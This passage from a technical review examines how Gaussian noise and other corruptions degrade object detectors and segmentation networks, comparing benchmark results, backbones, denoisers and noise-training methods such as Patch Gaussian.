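| MobileNet-V2 | 73.0 | 9.6 | 48.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 10.7 | 56.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.0 | 22.9 | 56.3 |
| Xception-41 | 77.8 | 27.9 | 54.7 |
| Xception-71 | 77.9 | 22.0 | 57.7 |

Noise harmed performance far more than blur did with every backbone, even though the noise averages exclude the strongest noise levels (signal-to-noise ratio below 10).

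In *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models*, Schiappa, Azad and colleagues (2023) found much smaller losses. They applied 17 corruptions at five levels to COCO and to ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes. Their main measure, relative robustness, is the share of the clean score that a model keeps. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the transformer-based segmentation network Mask2Former kept 56% of its mean IoU under Gaussian noise on COCO and 32% on ADE20K. DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-50 kept only 14% on Cityscapes. The three tests used different images, and the DeepLabv3+ test also used a different network and range of noise levels, so they don't give a single figure for how much accuracy a ResNet-50 model loses under Gaussian noise.

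### Backbones and heads

The head of a detector turns the backbone's features into boxes and classes. Michaelis and colleagues varied heads and backbones separately on COCO-C, which lets readers compare the benefit of improving each.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 |
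| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (32x4d) | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50, deformable | 40.0 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 |

The last three models have almost the same clean AP, about four points above the basic Faster R-CNN. Two of them improve the backbone, either by making it larger or by using deformable convolutions, whose filters adapt their sampling positions to the image. The third, Cascade R-CNN, improves the head. On corrupted images, the models with better backbones keep their full lead over the basic Faster R-CNN, while Cascade R-CNN's lead falls from 4.1 points to 1.9.

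Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a better head can't recover information the backbone has lost. They also found that each corruption except the blurs lowered accuracy by about the same number of points whichever of the tested backbones the detector used. This pattern therefore holds for Gaussian noise, at least in Faster R-CNN with ResNet and ResNeXt backbones.

Schiappa and colleagues report separate Gaussian noise results for masks on COCO. The last column of the table gives the approximate mask AP under noise, derived from their published absolute and relative scores. Rounding makes these values uncertain by about two points.

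| Model | Share kept, all 17 corruptions | Share kept, Gaussian noise | Mask AP in Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former, ResNet-50 | 68% | 52% | 23 |
| MaskDINO, ResNet-50 | 68% | 52% | 24 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-L | 81% | 73% | 35 |
| MaskDINO, Swin-L | 81% | 73% | 35 |
| ViT-Adapter-L | 80% | 68% | 32 |
| InternImage-XL | 81% | 75% | 36 |
| Painter | 82% | 69% | 20 |

Mask2Former and MaskDINO have different designs, but with the same backbone they keep the same share of their AP under Gaussian noise. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with Swin-L, a large transformer, raises that share from 52% to 73%. The improvement is smaller for some other corruptions, such as zoom blur, where Mask2Former's share rises from 47% to 54%.

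The reason Swin-L does better is less clear. Schiappa and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be more sensitive to noise than transformers. However, InternImage-XL, which keeps the largest share of its accuracy under Gaussian noise, is a convolutional network. It is also the largest of these models, with 387 million parameters, compared with 216 million for Mask2Former with Swin-L and 44 million for Mask2Former with ResNet-50. Size, or the training that goes with it, could explain the results just as well as the choice between convolutions and transformers.

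Size alone does not reliably predict robustness either. In tests by Kamann and colleagues, Xception-71 is deeper than Xception-41 and equally accurate on clean images, but it scores 22.0 under Gaussian noise, compared with 27.9 for Xception-41. The gap is wider under impulse noise, where Xception-71 scores 11.5 and Xception-41 scores 28.4. Their table lists one score per backbone, so variation between training runs might explain some of these differences.

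Painter handles several vision tasks by producing an image as its output. Schiappa and colleagues call it a compelling choice because it keeps the largest share of its AP across all corruptions. Under Gaussian noise, however, InternImage-XL and both Swin-L models keep a larger share. Painter's AP on clean images is also low, and under Gaussian noise it is less accurate than Mask2Former with the small ResNet-50 backbone, even though the latter loses nearly half of its AP.

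### Training against texture

A network that recognizes objects mainly by fine texture should suffer when noise covers that texture. Michaelis and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by adding a copy of every training image repainted in the style of a random artwork. The repainting replaces the original texture but leaves the objects in place. It raised Faster R-CNN's mPC on all three datasets:

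| Test images | mPC, ordinary training | mPC, with repainted copies | Change in clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-C | 48.6 | 56.2 | −0.1 |
| COCO-C | 18.2 | 20.4 | −1.7 |
| Cityscapes-C | 12.2 | 17.2 | −0.1 |

Masks improved in the same way. Mask R-CNN's average mask AP on Cityscapes-C rose from 10.0 to 14.9.

Kamann and colleagues question whether training on repainted images makes a network more robust by making it pay more attention to shape. When they repainted Cityscapes images with the same kind of technique, the results looked quite noisy, so a network trained on them might become more robust because it has already seen something like noise.

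Their own method, Painting-by-Numbers, removes texture without adding noise. It uses the human labels of a training image to paint each class a random flat colour, then blends this picture with the photograph. Half of the images in every training batch are blended this way. For the ResNet-50 backbone, the painted picture makes up 70% to 99% of the blend. The network can still learn from outlines, but colour and texture become unreliable.

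With this training, the ResNet-50 model's mean IoU in Gaussian noise rose from 10.7 to 35.7, while its score on clean images fell only from 76.6 to 76.1. All five backbones improved in Gaussian noise, by 8 to 25 points. The training brought no such gain for blur, which damages outlines as well as texture. These results support the texture explanation. But Kamann and colleagues chose the blending range by testing on Gaussian noise, so the gain reported for it is probably somewhat overstated.

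They also measured which classes fail. They put severe Gaussian noise only on the pixels of one class at a time, left the rest of the image clean, and recorded the percentage of that class's pixels that the network still labelled correctly. These are results for the ResNet-50 backbone at one of two severe noise strengths, and the other gave similar figures:

| Class | Clean image | Noise, ordinary training | Noise, Painting-by-Numbers |
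|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 98.8 | 5.8 | 97.4 |
| Car | 97.6 | 4.5 | 49.8 |
| Person | 91.5 | 8.1 | 50.1 |
| Bus | 92.8 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Traffic sign | 85.7 | 39.2 | 11.1 |
| Building | 96.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |

The ordinary network's apparent near-perfect recognition of buildings in noise is probably misleading. In fully noisy images, Kamann and colleagues saw it label large parts of the road as building. A network that labels any noisy area as building will find nearly all the building pixels. Counting false positives as well would reveal the error.

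Painting-by-Numbers helps most with roads, cars and people. Kamann and colleagues attribute the gain for cars to their distinctive shape and large number in the training set. The network still barely recognizes buses, and it does worse on traffic signs than before. An average over classes would show a clear improvement and hide both failures.

### Current detectors

The detectors in COCO-C date from 2019 or earlier, but newer detectors also lose accuracy on corrupted images. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested YOLOv9-m, YOLOv10-m, YOLO11-m and RT-DETR-l on a version of COCO with mixed corruptions. They applied one type of corruption to each image and raised its severity from level 1 to level 5. The AP of all four detectors, including RT-DETR-l, which is not a YOLO model, fell steadily as severity rose, and the curves had a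 similar shape.

Detectors can have similar curves on a mixture of corruptions but differ in their sensitivity to Gaussian noise. With 15 to 19 corruption types divided evenly among the 5,000 images, only about 300 images contain Gaussian noise. A detector could do much worse on those images without greatly changing its average.

COCO-Degradation avoids this problem because it applies every degradation to every image. Becker and colleagues plot AP against severity for the same four detectors, with a separate curve for each degradation, including Gaussian noise.

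The *Self-Aware* paper also examines whether a detector's confidence or internal features can reveal that an image is corrupted. It reports AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted image gets a higher corruption score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. A score based on the confidence of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, reached 53% at level 1 and 78% at level 5. A small additional network that reads YOLOv10-m's internal features reached 89% and 97% at the same levels.

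Under mild corruption, RetinaNet's confidence was barely better than guessing. These figures are averages over mixed corruptions, and "mild" is relative, since even level 1 Gaussian noise has a σ of about 20. The additional network detects poor image quality but does not predict whether a particular detection is wrong.

### Object size and object count

Open-vocabulary detectors look for whatever objects the user names in a text prompt, rather than a fixed list of classes. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) compared six families of these detectors, including GLIP, GLEE and YOLO-World.

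Pathak and colleagues use "noise" mainly to mean pixelation, simulated air turbulence and motion blur. None of these adds an independent random error to each pixel, so the results are only indirect evidence about Gaussian noise. Their supplementary tests use corruptions closer to Gaussian noise, namely ISO noise (an imitation of sensor noise at high camera sensitivity) and salt-and-pepper noise, and they report a similar trend across backbones.

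The backbone again explains much of the difference between models. On pixelated COCO images, the versions of GLIP, MM-Grounding-DINO and GLEE with a Swin-L backbone kept 67%, 71% and 70% of their AP, although their other components and training data differ. The YOLO-World models, which use convolutional backbones, kept only 14% to 27%. Across models, the share of AP kept correlated more strongly with detector size (0.68) than with the amount of pretraining data (0.35).

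Pathak and colleagues conclude that training matters little compared with the backbone. Some of their own figures qualify this. RegionCLIP with a ResNet-50 kept 35% of its AP without further training on COCO and 55% with it. The Swin-L version of GLEE kept 82% after its first training stage and 70% after its third. (The later version was still more accurate on pixelated images, with an AP of 42.2 against 36.2, because its clean AP had risen much more.)

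The images matter as well as the model. ODinW-13, a collection of 13 smaller datasets, appeared far more robust than COCO under strong pixelation. Models kept about 60% of their AP on it, nearly twice the share on COCO. Pathak and colleagues trace this to easier images:

| | ODinW-13 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Objects of at most 32 × 32 pixels | about 10% | about 42% |
| Images with a single object | about 50% | about 12% |

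A comparison with a third dataset, LVIS, supports this explanation. LVIS has the same photographs as COCO but labels 1,203 classes instead of 80. Models kept a similar share of their AP on both datasets, so the larger number of classes made little difference.

Within COCO, detectors kept more of their accuracy on objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels than on those of at most 32 by 32. They were very robust on images with one or two objects. They lost more accuracy as the number of objects rose above three, and the loss levelled off at around ten. Overlap between objects had hardly any effect. Crowded images tend to contain smaller objects, so part of the effect of object count may be due to their size.

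Pixelation almost inevitably puts small objects at a disadvantage, because it shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. At severity 4 it shrinks the image by a factor of 16, so an object 32 pixels wide is only two pixels wide before enlargement. Gaussian noise removes no pixels, and a network can still average over them. In theory, noise should also harm small objects most, and the low score on Cityscapes-C is consistent with that. But the size of the effect in Pathak and colleagues' tests can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for noise.

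### From benchmark scores to noise levels and causes

The advantage of strong backbones is the best-supported pattern that the benchmarks reveal across models. Michaelis et al., Schiappa et al. and Pathak et al. all found it, using different models and different sets of corruptions. A developer choosing between a ResNet-50 and a Swin-L for noisy images has good reason to start with the Swin-L if the computing budget allows it.

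The same scores are a poor guide to how much noise a model can tolerate. Suppose two models each keep an average of 52% of their AP over the five ImageNet-C levels of Gaussian noise:

| σ (0 to 255) | 20.4 | 30.6 | 45.9 | 66.3 | 96.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 55% | 42% | 38% | 35% | 52% |
| Model B | 75% | 70% | 65% | 45% | 5% | 52% |

With linear interpolation between the points, model A drops to half its clean AP at a σ of about 36 and model B at about 61, even though their averages are identical. Publishing all five values would show this difference, but not the σ below 20 at which model B had lost the first quarter of its AP.

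A user also cannot predict the loss of accuracy from how much a corruption changes the image. Pixel error is a poor guide across different kinds of corruption, and structural similarity (SSIM) is only slightly better. In Michaelis and colleagues' tests, accuracy tended to be higher under corruptions that better preserved SSIM, but the correlation was only 0.48, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variation between corruptions.

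Comparing corruptions by name can mislead because their strengths may differ. In the Schiappa tests, Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its mask AP under shot noise but only 52% under Gaussian noise, probably because the shot noise was weaker. In the Kamann tests, by contrast, the two kinds of noise gave scores within 1.4 points of each other for every ordinarily trained backbone. They also have nearly the same PSNR at each level in COCO-Degradation.

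Most comparisons between models don't show why one is more robust than another. Swin-L and ResNet-50, for example, differ in design, size and often training data, any of which could explain the gap between them. Michaelis and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment by changing the backbone of Faster R-CNN while keeping the head and training procedure the same. However, their published averages combine Gaussian noise with 14 other corruptions.

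## Experiments that vary only Gaussian noise, with denoising and noise training

Researchers who study Gaussian noise alone can test weaker noise than the corruption benchmarks include, and can try removing the noise before detection or training the detector on noisy images. Their results seem to conflict. Five YOLO models lost only about three points of mAP at σ = 30, while a RetinaNet lost almost two thirds of its AP at σ = 64. Denoising improved detection in two studies and slightly worsened it in a third. Most of these conflicts come from differences in noise level, test images and training. In this section, σ is on the 0 to 255 scale unless stated otherwise.

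### Five YOLO versions on photographs of people

*Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise on YOLO-Based Object Detection*, a preprint from July 2026, covers the medium-sized versions of YOLOv8 to YOLOv12. The images come from PnPLO, a public set of 1,339 photographs of people and things that resemble them, such as statues, mannequins and robots. The training set contains 70% of the images, the validation set 15%, and the test set 15%, or about 200 images. The noise levels are σ = 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30.

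| Detector | mAP at IoU 0.50, clean | σ = 30 | mAP at 0.50 to 0.95, clean | σ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8m | 89.9 | 86.8 | 66.1 | 59.8 |
| YOLOv9m | 88.5 | 86.5 | 63.4 | 59.2 |
| YOLOv10m | 87.7 | 84.8 | 63.1 | 57.8 |
| YOLOv11m | 88.3 | 84.3 | 62.0 | 57.5 |
| YOLOv12m | 89.1 | 86.5 | 62.8 | 57.2 |

(For YOLOv8m at σ = 30, the preprint's text gives 60.5 instead of the 59.8 in its table.)

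On average, the detectors lost 3% of their mAP at the lenient threshold and 8% over the full range of thresholds. The larger loss at strict thresholds suggests that many boxes were still on the right object but fitted it less closely. The detectors also missed more people. Recall fell by 4.5 points on average, while precision fell by only 1.9.

These small losses in mAP could still matter in a product with a fixed confidence threshold. In one photograph of two people, most versions detected both under weak noise, with confidences of about 0.80 to 0.92. At σ = 20 and 30, several versions detected only one person, and confidence fell to 0.34–0.60.

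A test set of 200 images is too small to rank the five versions. If it contains 400 people, a recall of 85% has a standard error of 1.8 points, about as large as most of the differences between detectors. The ranking also depends on the measure. YOLOv9m lost the least mAP at IoU 0.50 (2.0 points) and YOLOv11m the most (3.9), but in accuracy at a fixed threshold, YOLOv11m lost only 1.5 points and YOLOv9m lost 5.6. The preprint mentions repeated runs and 95% confidence intervals, but its tables give only single values.

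YOLOv8m lost 2.7 points of its stricter mAP at σ = 1, more than 40% of what it lost at σ = 30. Noise at σ = 1 is invisible, so a loss this large is hard to explain as an effect of noise. YOLOv11m's mAP at IoU 0.50 fell to 84.6 at σ = 5 and then rose to 87.0 at σ = 10. The accuracy of a fixed detector tested on the same images should change more smoothly as noise increases.

Part of the drop at σ = 1 may come from the preprint's use of the best clean score from any training epoch. More seriously, the detectors may have been retrained at each noise level. One passage says that the clean-trained models processed the noisy images directly, but another lists "no denoising" among the methods followed by retraining. If the models were retrained, ordinary variation between training runs would explain the ups and downs. The small losses in the table would then be losses *after* noise training, and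 a detector trained only on clean images might lose much more.

### Denoising followed by retraining

The same preprint tests five denoisers by denoising the images at each noise level, retraining each YOLO model on the denoised images and measuring its accuracy again. The last column gives the change in mAP at IoU 0.50 compared with no denoising, averaged over the five detectors and the five levels from σ = 1 to σ = 30.

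| Denoiser | How it works | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| BM3D | groups similar patches of the image and filters them together | −0.5 |
| Gaussian filter | averages neighbouring pixels, over a wider area for stronger noise | −0.9 |
| DnCNN | a 17-layer network predicts the noise, then subtracts it | −1.3 |
| Tuned autoencoder | an autoencoder whose settings a search algorithm chose | −3.2 |
| Autoencoder | a network condenses the image into coarser features and rebuilds it | −3.5 |

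The five changes the preprint reports for retraining on denoised data are all negative, which contradicts its conclusion that this retraining "recovers a substantial fraction of the lost accuracy". The preprint treats BM3D as a success because its scores stay closest to those without denoising, but a denoiser that restores accuracy has to exceed those scores.

The preprint's tables give full results for the Gaussian filter, which show how the deficit develops. These are averages over the five detectors:

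| σ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP at IoU 0.50, no denoising | 88.7 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 85.8 |
| mAP at IoU 0.50, filter and retraining | 88.7 | 88.3 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 83.9 |
| mAP at 0.50 to 0.95, no denoising | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 58.3 |
| mAP at 0.50 to 0.95, filter and retraining | 63.5 | 62.8 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 59.0 | 57.3 |

At IoU 0.50, the filter goes from a lead of 0.3 points at σ = 1 to a deficit of 1.9 at σ = 30, whereas a useful denoiser should help more as the noise grows. The filter probably does worse at high noise because its averaging window is wider and removes more of the image's own detail.

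BM3D may be harmless, since more than two fifths of its average deficit comes from a single case, YOLOv11m at σ = 5, which scored 79.3 with BM3D and 84.6 without denoising. Without that case, the deficit is 0.3 points, which is too small to measure with 200 images. The autoencoders' losses of more than three points are harder to dismiss.

The preprint concludes that preserving structure matters more for detection than removing noise. Its main argument is that the autoencoder reconstructs pixels best but gives the worst detection results. This is plausible, but the preprint gives no PSNR for any denoiser, so readers can't check whether the autoencoder reconstructed pixels best.

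### Cars and people seen from drones

In their drone study, Makarichev and colleagues found that denoising does help. They tested the nano and medium versions of YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, which they had trained on VisDrone, a set of 6,471 aerial images with about 370,000 labelled objects. Most of their tests used a separate collection of aerial traffic images called TAI, with particular attention to cars. Besides mAP they report F1, which combines precision and recall:

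F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

On clean TAI images, F1 was at least 0.90 for four models and 0.86 for the other two. Noise up to σ = 7 made almost no difference. At σ = 25, F1 fell by about 0.05 for every model except YOLOv5m, which barely changed but was already less accurate than most of the others. mAP fell more, by 0.10 or more for the nano versions at σ = 25. The average IoU hardly changed.

Makarichev and colleagues then denoised the images with either BM3D or DRUNet, a neural network, and ran the same clean-trained detectors on them. They gave both denoisers the true σ. F1 and mAP improved at σ = 15 and σ = 25, mainly for the nano models, whose mAP rose by about 0.10 at σ = 25. BM3D did slightly better than DRUNet. The largest gain in F1 was 0.14, for YOLOv11n at σ = 25. That is nearly three times the typical loss of 0.05, so either noise had lowered this model's F1 unusually far or the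 model did better on denoised images than on clean ones.

Training on noise gave weaker results than denoising, even though each model was trained and tested at the same σ. At σ = 15, noise training raised mAP for the nano versions but lowered it for the medium ones. At σ = 25, it again helped only the nano versions, and denoising helped them considerably more. Makarichev and colleagues suggest that larger models are less sensitive to noise because they can analyse images better.

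The experimenters knew σ, which gave both denoising and noise training an advantage. On a working drone, software would have to estimate σ from each image, then pass it to the denoiser or choose a detector trained at a similar noise level.

Noise reduced accuracy more for smaller objects. Part of VisDrone consists mostly of people and vehicles that cover fewer than 150 pixels, about 12 by 12. On these images, strong noise lowered IoU as well as mAP. Denoising and noise training each restored mAP at σ = 25 almost to its value on clean images. The same group's earlier study, *UAV Image Denoising and Its Impact on Performance of Object Localization* (2025), covered eleven detectors, including versions of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. In that study, filtering improved detection less for objects of fewer than 200 pixels than for larger ones, so the benefit for small objects seems to depend on the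 images and detectors.

Makarichev and colleagues repeated the comparison with Poisson noise, also called shot noise, which grows stronger with brightness. BM3D and DRUNet are designed for noise of constant strength, so the team first applied the Anscombe transform, which replaces each pixel value x with 2√(x + 3/8) and makes the noise almost constant in strength. They then denoised the result and reversed the transform.

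Images with the Poisson noise had an average PSNR of 29.3 dB, equivalent to Gaussian noise with σ of about 9. The noise lowered F1 and mAP on VisDrone by about 0.06. BM3D raised the PSNR to 36.2 dB and DRUNet to 37.4 dB, and either one restored detection almost to its level on clean images. Training on Poisson noise also helped, but scores were about 0.02 lower than with denoising.

Denoising is the slowest step. On a desktop graphics card, the six detectors needed between 23 and 108 milliseconds per image. In the group's earlier measurements, DRUNet took roughly ten times as long as detection, and ordinary BM3D took roughly a hundred times as long. A version of BM3D for graphics cards takes about as long as DRUNet.

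### Stronger noise and an unchanged detector

Neither of these studies goes beyond σ = 30, where detectors have little accuracy to regain. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Resilient Masked Face Detection Using Quantized DnCNN and YOLO*, went up to σ = 81. They trained YOLOv11 on clean images of faces with and without masks, and placed a ready-made DnCNN in front of it without retraining either network. The test set had 7,148 images. These are the scores for mAP at IoU 0.50:

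| σ | Noisy images | After DnCNN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9 | – | – |
| 25.5 | 79.3 | 84.4 | 5.1 |
| 57 | 48.9 | 81.2 | 32.3 |
| 81 | 26.2 | 72.3 | 46.1 |

At every noise level, the denoiser recovered more than three quarters of the lost mAP. Without denoising, the detector mostly failed by missing faces. At σ = 81, recall fell from 82% to 21%, while precision fell from 85% to 58%.

Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. At σ = 25.5, the mAP over strict thresholds is 61.9 after denoising, higher than the 57.3 on clean images. On a small embedded computer, the score for noisy images at σ = 81 is 52.2 instead of 26.2, although the detector and validation set are the same, and denoising adds only 12 points there. The size of the improvement from denoising is therefore less certain than the finding that denoising helps this detector.

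The denoiser's speed is again a problem. On the embedded computer, the detector processed 26 noisy images per second alone and fewer than 8 with the fastest version of the denoiser.

### Why the studies disagree about denoising

The detector's training is probably the main reason. Makarichev et al. and Choi et al. used detectors trained on clean images, so a denoiser could help by making noisy images look more like the training data. *Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise on YOLO-Based Object Detection* trained its detectors on the denoised images. Its comparison models may also have been trained on noisy images, in which case they had already adapted to the noise.

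A denoiser combines the noisy pixels with general assumptions about what images look like, so it can't recover information about the scene that the noisy image no longer contains. A large detector with enough noisy training data could learn to do the same, and a separate denoiser would then add little and might remove useful detail. Denoising should help more when the detector is small or was trained only on clean images. This agrees with the large gains for nano models in the drone study, whereas the preprint tested only medium models.

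The denoisers also differed in quality. The preprint trained its neural denoisers on four small patches per training image, fewer than 4,000 patches at a time. Choi and colleagues used a denoiser that others had already trained. BM3D needs no training, but the preprint's settings kept its noise parameter at σ = 2.55 or higher, so it smoothed images with noise of σ = 1 more than necessary.

A single experiment could separate these explanations by testing one detector design in four conditions:

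| Training images | Test images | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| clean | noisy | loss without any remedy |
| clean | denoised | effect of denoising alone |
| noisy | noisy | effect of noise training alone |
| denoised | denoised | effect of denoising with retraining |

Makarichev and colleagues tested the first three conditions. The preprint covers the fourth and either the first or the third, but its descriptions conflict, so it is unclear which. Until someone tests all four on the same images, the preprint's results can't show that denoising is useless for an ordinary detector trained on clean images.

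### Why the losses look smaller than on COCO-C

Faster R-CNN lost half of its AP on COCO-C, whereas YOLOv8m lost 3% of its mAP at σ = 30. The noise levels explain much of this gap. A σ of 30 is only about level 2 of COCO-C's five Gaussian noise levels, and the COCO-C average also includes 14 other corruptions.

The next table lists three experiments in order of noise level. All scores are mAP at IoU 0.50. The RetinaNet result comes from *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019).

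| Detector | Test images | σ | Clean | Noisy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | faces | 25.5 | 85.9 | 79.3 | 92% |
| YOLOv8m | people and look-alikes | 30 | 89.9 | 86.8 | 97% |
| YOLOv11 | faces | 57 | 85.9 | 48.9 | 57% |
| RetinaNet | COCO | 64 | 50.8 | 19.3 | 38% |
| YOLOv11 | faces | 81 | 85.9 | 26.2 | 31% |

The face detector lost 8% of its mAP by σ = 25.5 and 43% by σ = 57, so testing only up to σ = 30 would miss most of the decline. The three detectors performed different tasks, so their results do not form a single curve.

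COCO is also the harder test because it has 80 classes and many small objects, whereas PnPLO covers only people and objects that look like them. Most PnPLO photographs are about 500 pixels wide, and the software enlarges them to 640, which slightly weakens any pixel noise added beforehand. The preprint's detectors may also have trained on noise, while Michaelis and colleagues excluded the test corruptions from training.

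A fourth result shows how much the exact kind of noise can matter. *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models* (Nabahirwa, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly the same YOLO versions on 1,000 underwater images. It added Gaussian noise with σ = 10 and salt-and-pepper noise that turned 1% of pixels black or white. YOLOv8m's mAP at IoU 0.50 fell from 75.8 to 18.1. In the PnPLO experiment, Gaussian noise of the same σ lowered it only from 89.9 to 89.1.

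The black and white pixels probably caused much of this collapse, though the underwater images may also be more vulnerable because of their low contrast. Nabahirwa and colleagues did not test the two kinds of noise separately, so their result doesn't measure robustness to Gaussian noise alone at σ = 10.

### A segmentation network at σ = 100

One segmentation network appears to withstand far stronger noise than any of these detectors. *CAM-Seg* (Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gaussian noise with σ = 100, slightly stronger than the highest ImageNet-C level, lowered its network's score on Cityscapes street scenes by less than 2%. DeepLabv3+ lost most of its mean IoU on the same dataset under mostly weaker noise.

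CAM-Seg treats segmentation as image generation. A frozen autoencoder compresses the photograph into an array of numbers, called an embedding. A transformer and a diffusion model then generate a second embedding, which the autoencoder decodes into a picture where each colour stands for a class. The diffusion model learns by removing noise from the embeddings of these class pictures, but Ahmed and colleagues describe no training on noisy photographs, so ordinary noise training does not explain the result.

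The paper gives two different figures for the loss under Gaussian noise. The section on noise reports a drop of less than 2%, but the abstract reports that the network keeps about 95% of its clean score. With a clean score of 70.2, the first figure implies a loss of at most two points and the second a loss of about 3.5.

The score may hide some damage. Ahmed and colleagues call it average precision, but they also describe the class scores behind it simply as precision. If each class score is the share of pixels given that label that belong to the class, a network could miss half of a car without losing points for "car", as long as the pixels it did label were correct. Mean IoU would be lower because it also counts the pixels the network missed.

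Resizing may also have weakened the noise. Cityscapes images have 2048 by 1024 pixels, and the network's largest input is 768 by 768. If the noise was added before resizing, area averaging at that ratio would reduce σ from 100 to about 53. That is still strong noise, so resizing alone would not explain a loss of only 2%.

Ahmed and colleagues tested no other segmentation network on their noisy images. Testing DeepLabv3+ on the same files and measuring the images' PSNR at the network's input would show whether CAM-Seg is unusually robust or the noise was weaker than its σ suggests. Without these checks, the result differs too much from other measurements to count as evidence that segmentation networks can tolerate σ = 100.

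### Training on noisy patches

Adding Gaussian noise to whole training images makes networks more robust to noise but often less accurate on clean images. In 2019, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues proposed Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to only part of each image:

1. Scale the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and draw σ at random between 0 and a chosen maximum.
2. Make a copy of the image, add Gaussian noise with this σ to the copy and clip the values.
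3. Choose a random point in the image and replace a square patch around it with the same patch from the noisy copy.

Patch Gaussian is the same as adding noise to the whole image when the patch is very large, and it resembles Cutout when the noise is very strong. Cutout is an older method that blanks out a random square so that the network learns to use the rest of the object. It tends to improve accuracy on clean images but does little for robustness to noise. For their ImageNet classifiers, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose a maximum σ of 1.0 for the patch, which almost destroys it, and only 0.1 for whole-image noise.

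They also trained three RetinaNet detectors on COCO and tested them with σ = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 64:

| Training | AP on clean images | AP at σ = 64 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 33.2 | 11.6 | 35% |
| noise on whole images | 29.3 | 26.1 | 89% |
| Patch Gaussian | 34.2 | 26.1 | 76% |

Both kinds of noise training more than doubled AP on noisy images. Training with whole-image noise lowered AP on clean images by 3.9 points, while training with Patch Gaussian raised it by one point. The detector trained on whole-image noise keeps the largest share of its clean AP on noisy images only because its clean AP is lower.

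The ordinary detector's results also support the prediction that noise harms small objects most. It kept 29% of its AP on small objects and 36% on large ones. Its AP fell by similar percentages at IoU thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75 (62% and 67%). This suggests that at σ = 64 the detector mainly missed objects or ranked them badly, whereas at σ = 30 the PnPLO detectors mainly placed boxes less precisely.

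Gontijo Lopes and colleagues attribute the drawback of whole-image noise to the frequencies that a network learns to use. In their tests on classifiers, training on such noise made the first layers discard high frequencies, including some useful detail. Networks trained with Patch Gaussian kept using high frequencies in their first layers but were less sensitive to high-frequency noise. A plausible reason is that every training image still contained clean areas where fine detail was reliable.

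More recent work supports the idea of limiting the amount of noise. Nabahirwa and colleagues trained YOLOv12m on underwater images, with noise in different shares of each batch. Half of the noisy images had Gaussian noise with a total σ of about 22, and the other half had salt-and-pepper noise. These are the results for mAP at IoU 0.50:

| Share of noisy training images | Clean test images | Noisy test images |
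|---|---|---|
| none | 77.0 | 29.2 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 51.2 |
| 66% | 69.7 | 45.1 |

With noise in 10% of the images, the detector became much more robust without losing clean mAP. With noise in 66%, it did worse on both tests. Nabahirwa and colleagues suggest that the larger share made the model overfit to the distortions. Such differences could also depend on the training run, so the exact best share may not carry over to another dataset.

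The medium YOLO models in the drone study gained nothing from noise training at σ = 25, while RetinaNet gained 14.5 points at σ = 64. These results are compatible because there was less accuracy to recover at σ = 25 and because Makarichev and colleagues adapted existing models to a single noise level, whereas Gontijo Lopes and colleagues used a range of levels.

Noise training is more useful if it also protects against other kinds of corruption. For classifiers, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues measured this with the mean corruption error, which compares a model's error rate with that of an ordinary network. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C images without extra JPEG compression, the results were as follows, with lower values being better:

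| Training | All tested corruptions | Without the noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| noise on whole images | 0.898 | 0.991 |
| Patch Gaussian | 0.872 | 0.969 |

Patch Gaussian reduced the error by 13% overall but by only 3% when the noise corruptions were excluded. Training with noise over the whole image gave almost no benefit on corruptions other than noise. On the original, compressed ImageNet-C images, whole-image noise made the classifier slightly worse in fog, while Patch Gaussian made it slightly better. Patch Gaussian helped a larger network, ResNet-200, more, reducing its error on the corruptions other than noise from 0.883 to 0.818.

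The evidence for detectors is narrower. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested RetinaNet only on clean images and images with Gaussian noise, and Nabahirwa and colleagues tested their noise-trained models only on clean and noisy images. A developer who trains a detector on Gaussian noise therefore needs to test it separately on blur, fog and compression before claiming wider robustness.

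## How to test whether an explanation survives noise

People can't label which pixels a detector relied on to find a car, so a test of explanations has no ground truth like the object labels used to compute AP. Instead, a tester can compare the attribution maps of the clean and noisy images, and can check each map by removing parts of the image and measuring how the detector's output changes. For both approaches, the tester must specify exactly what the map explains.

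### Explaining one detection

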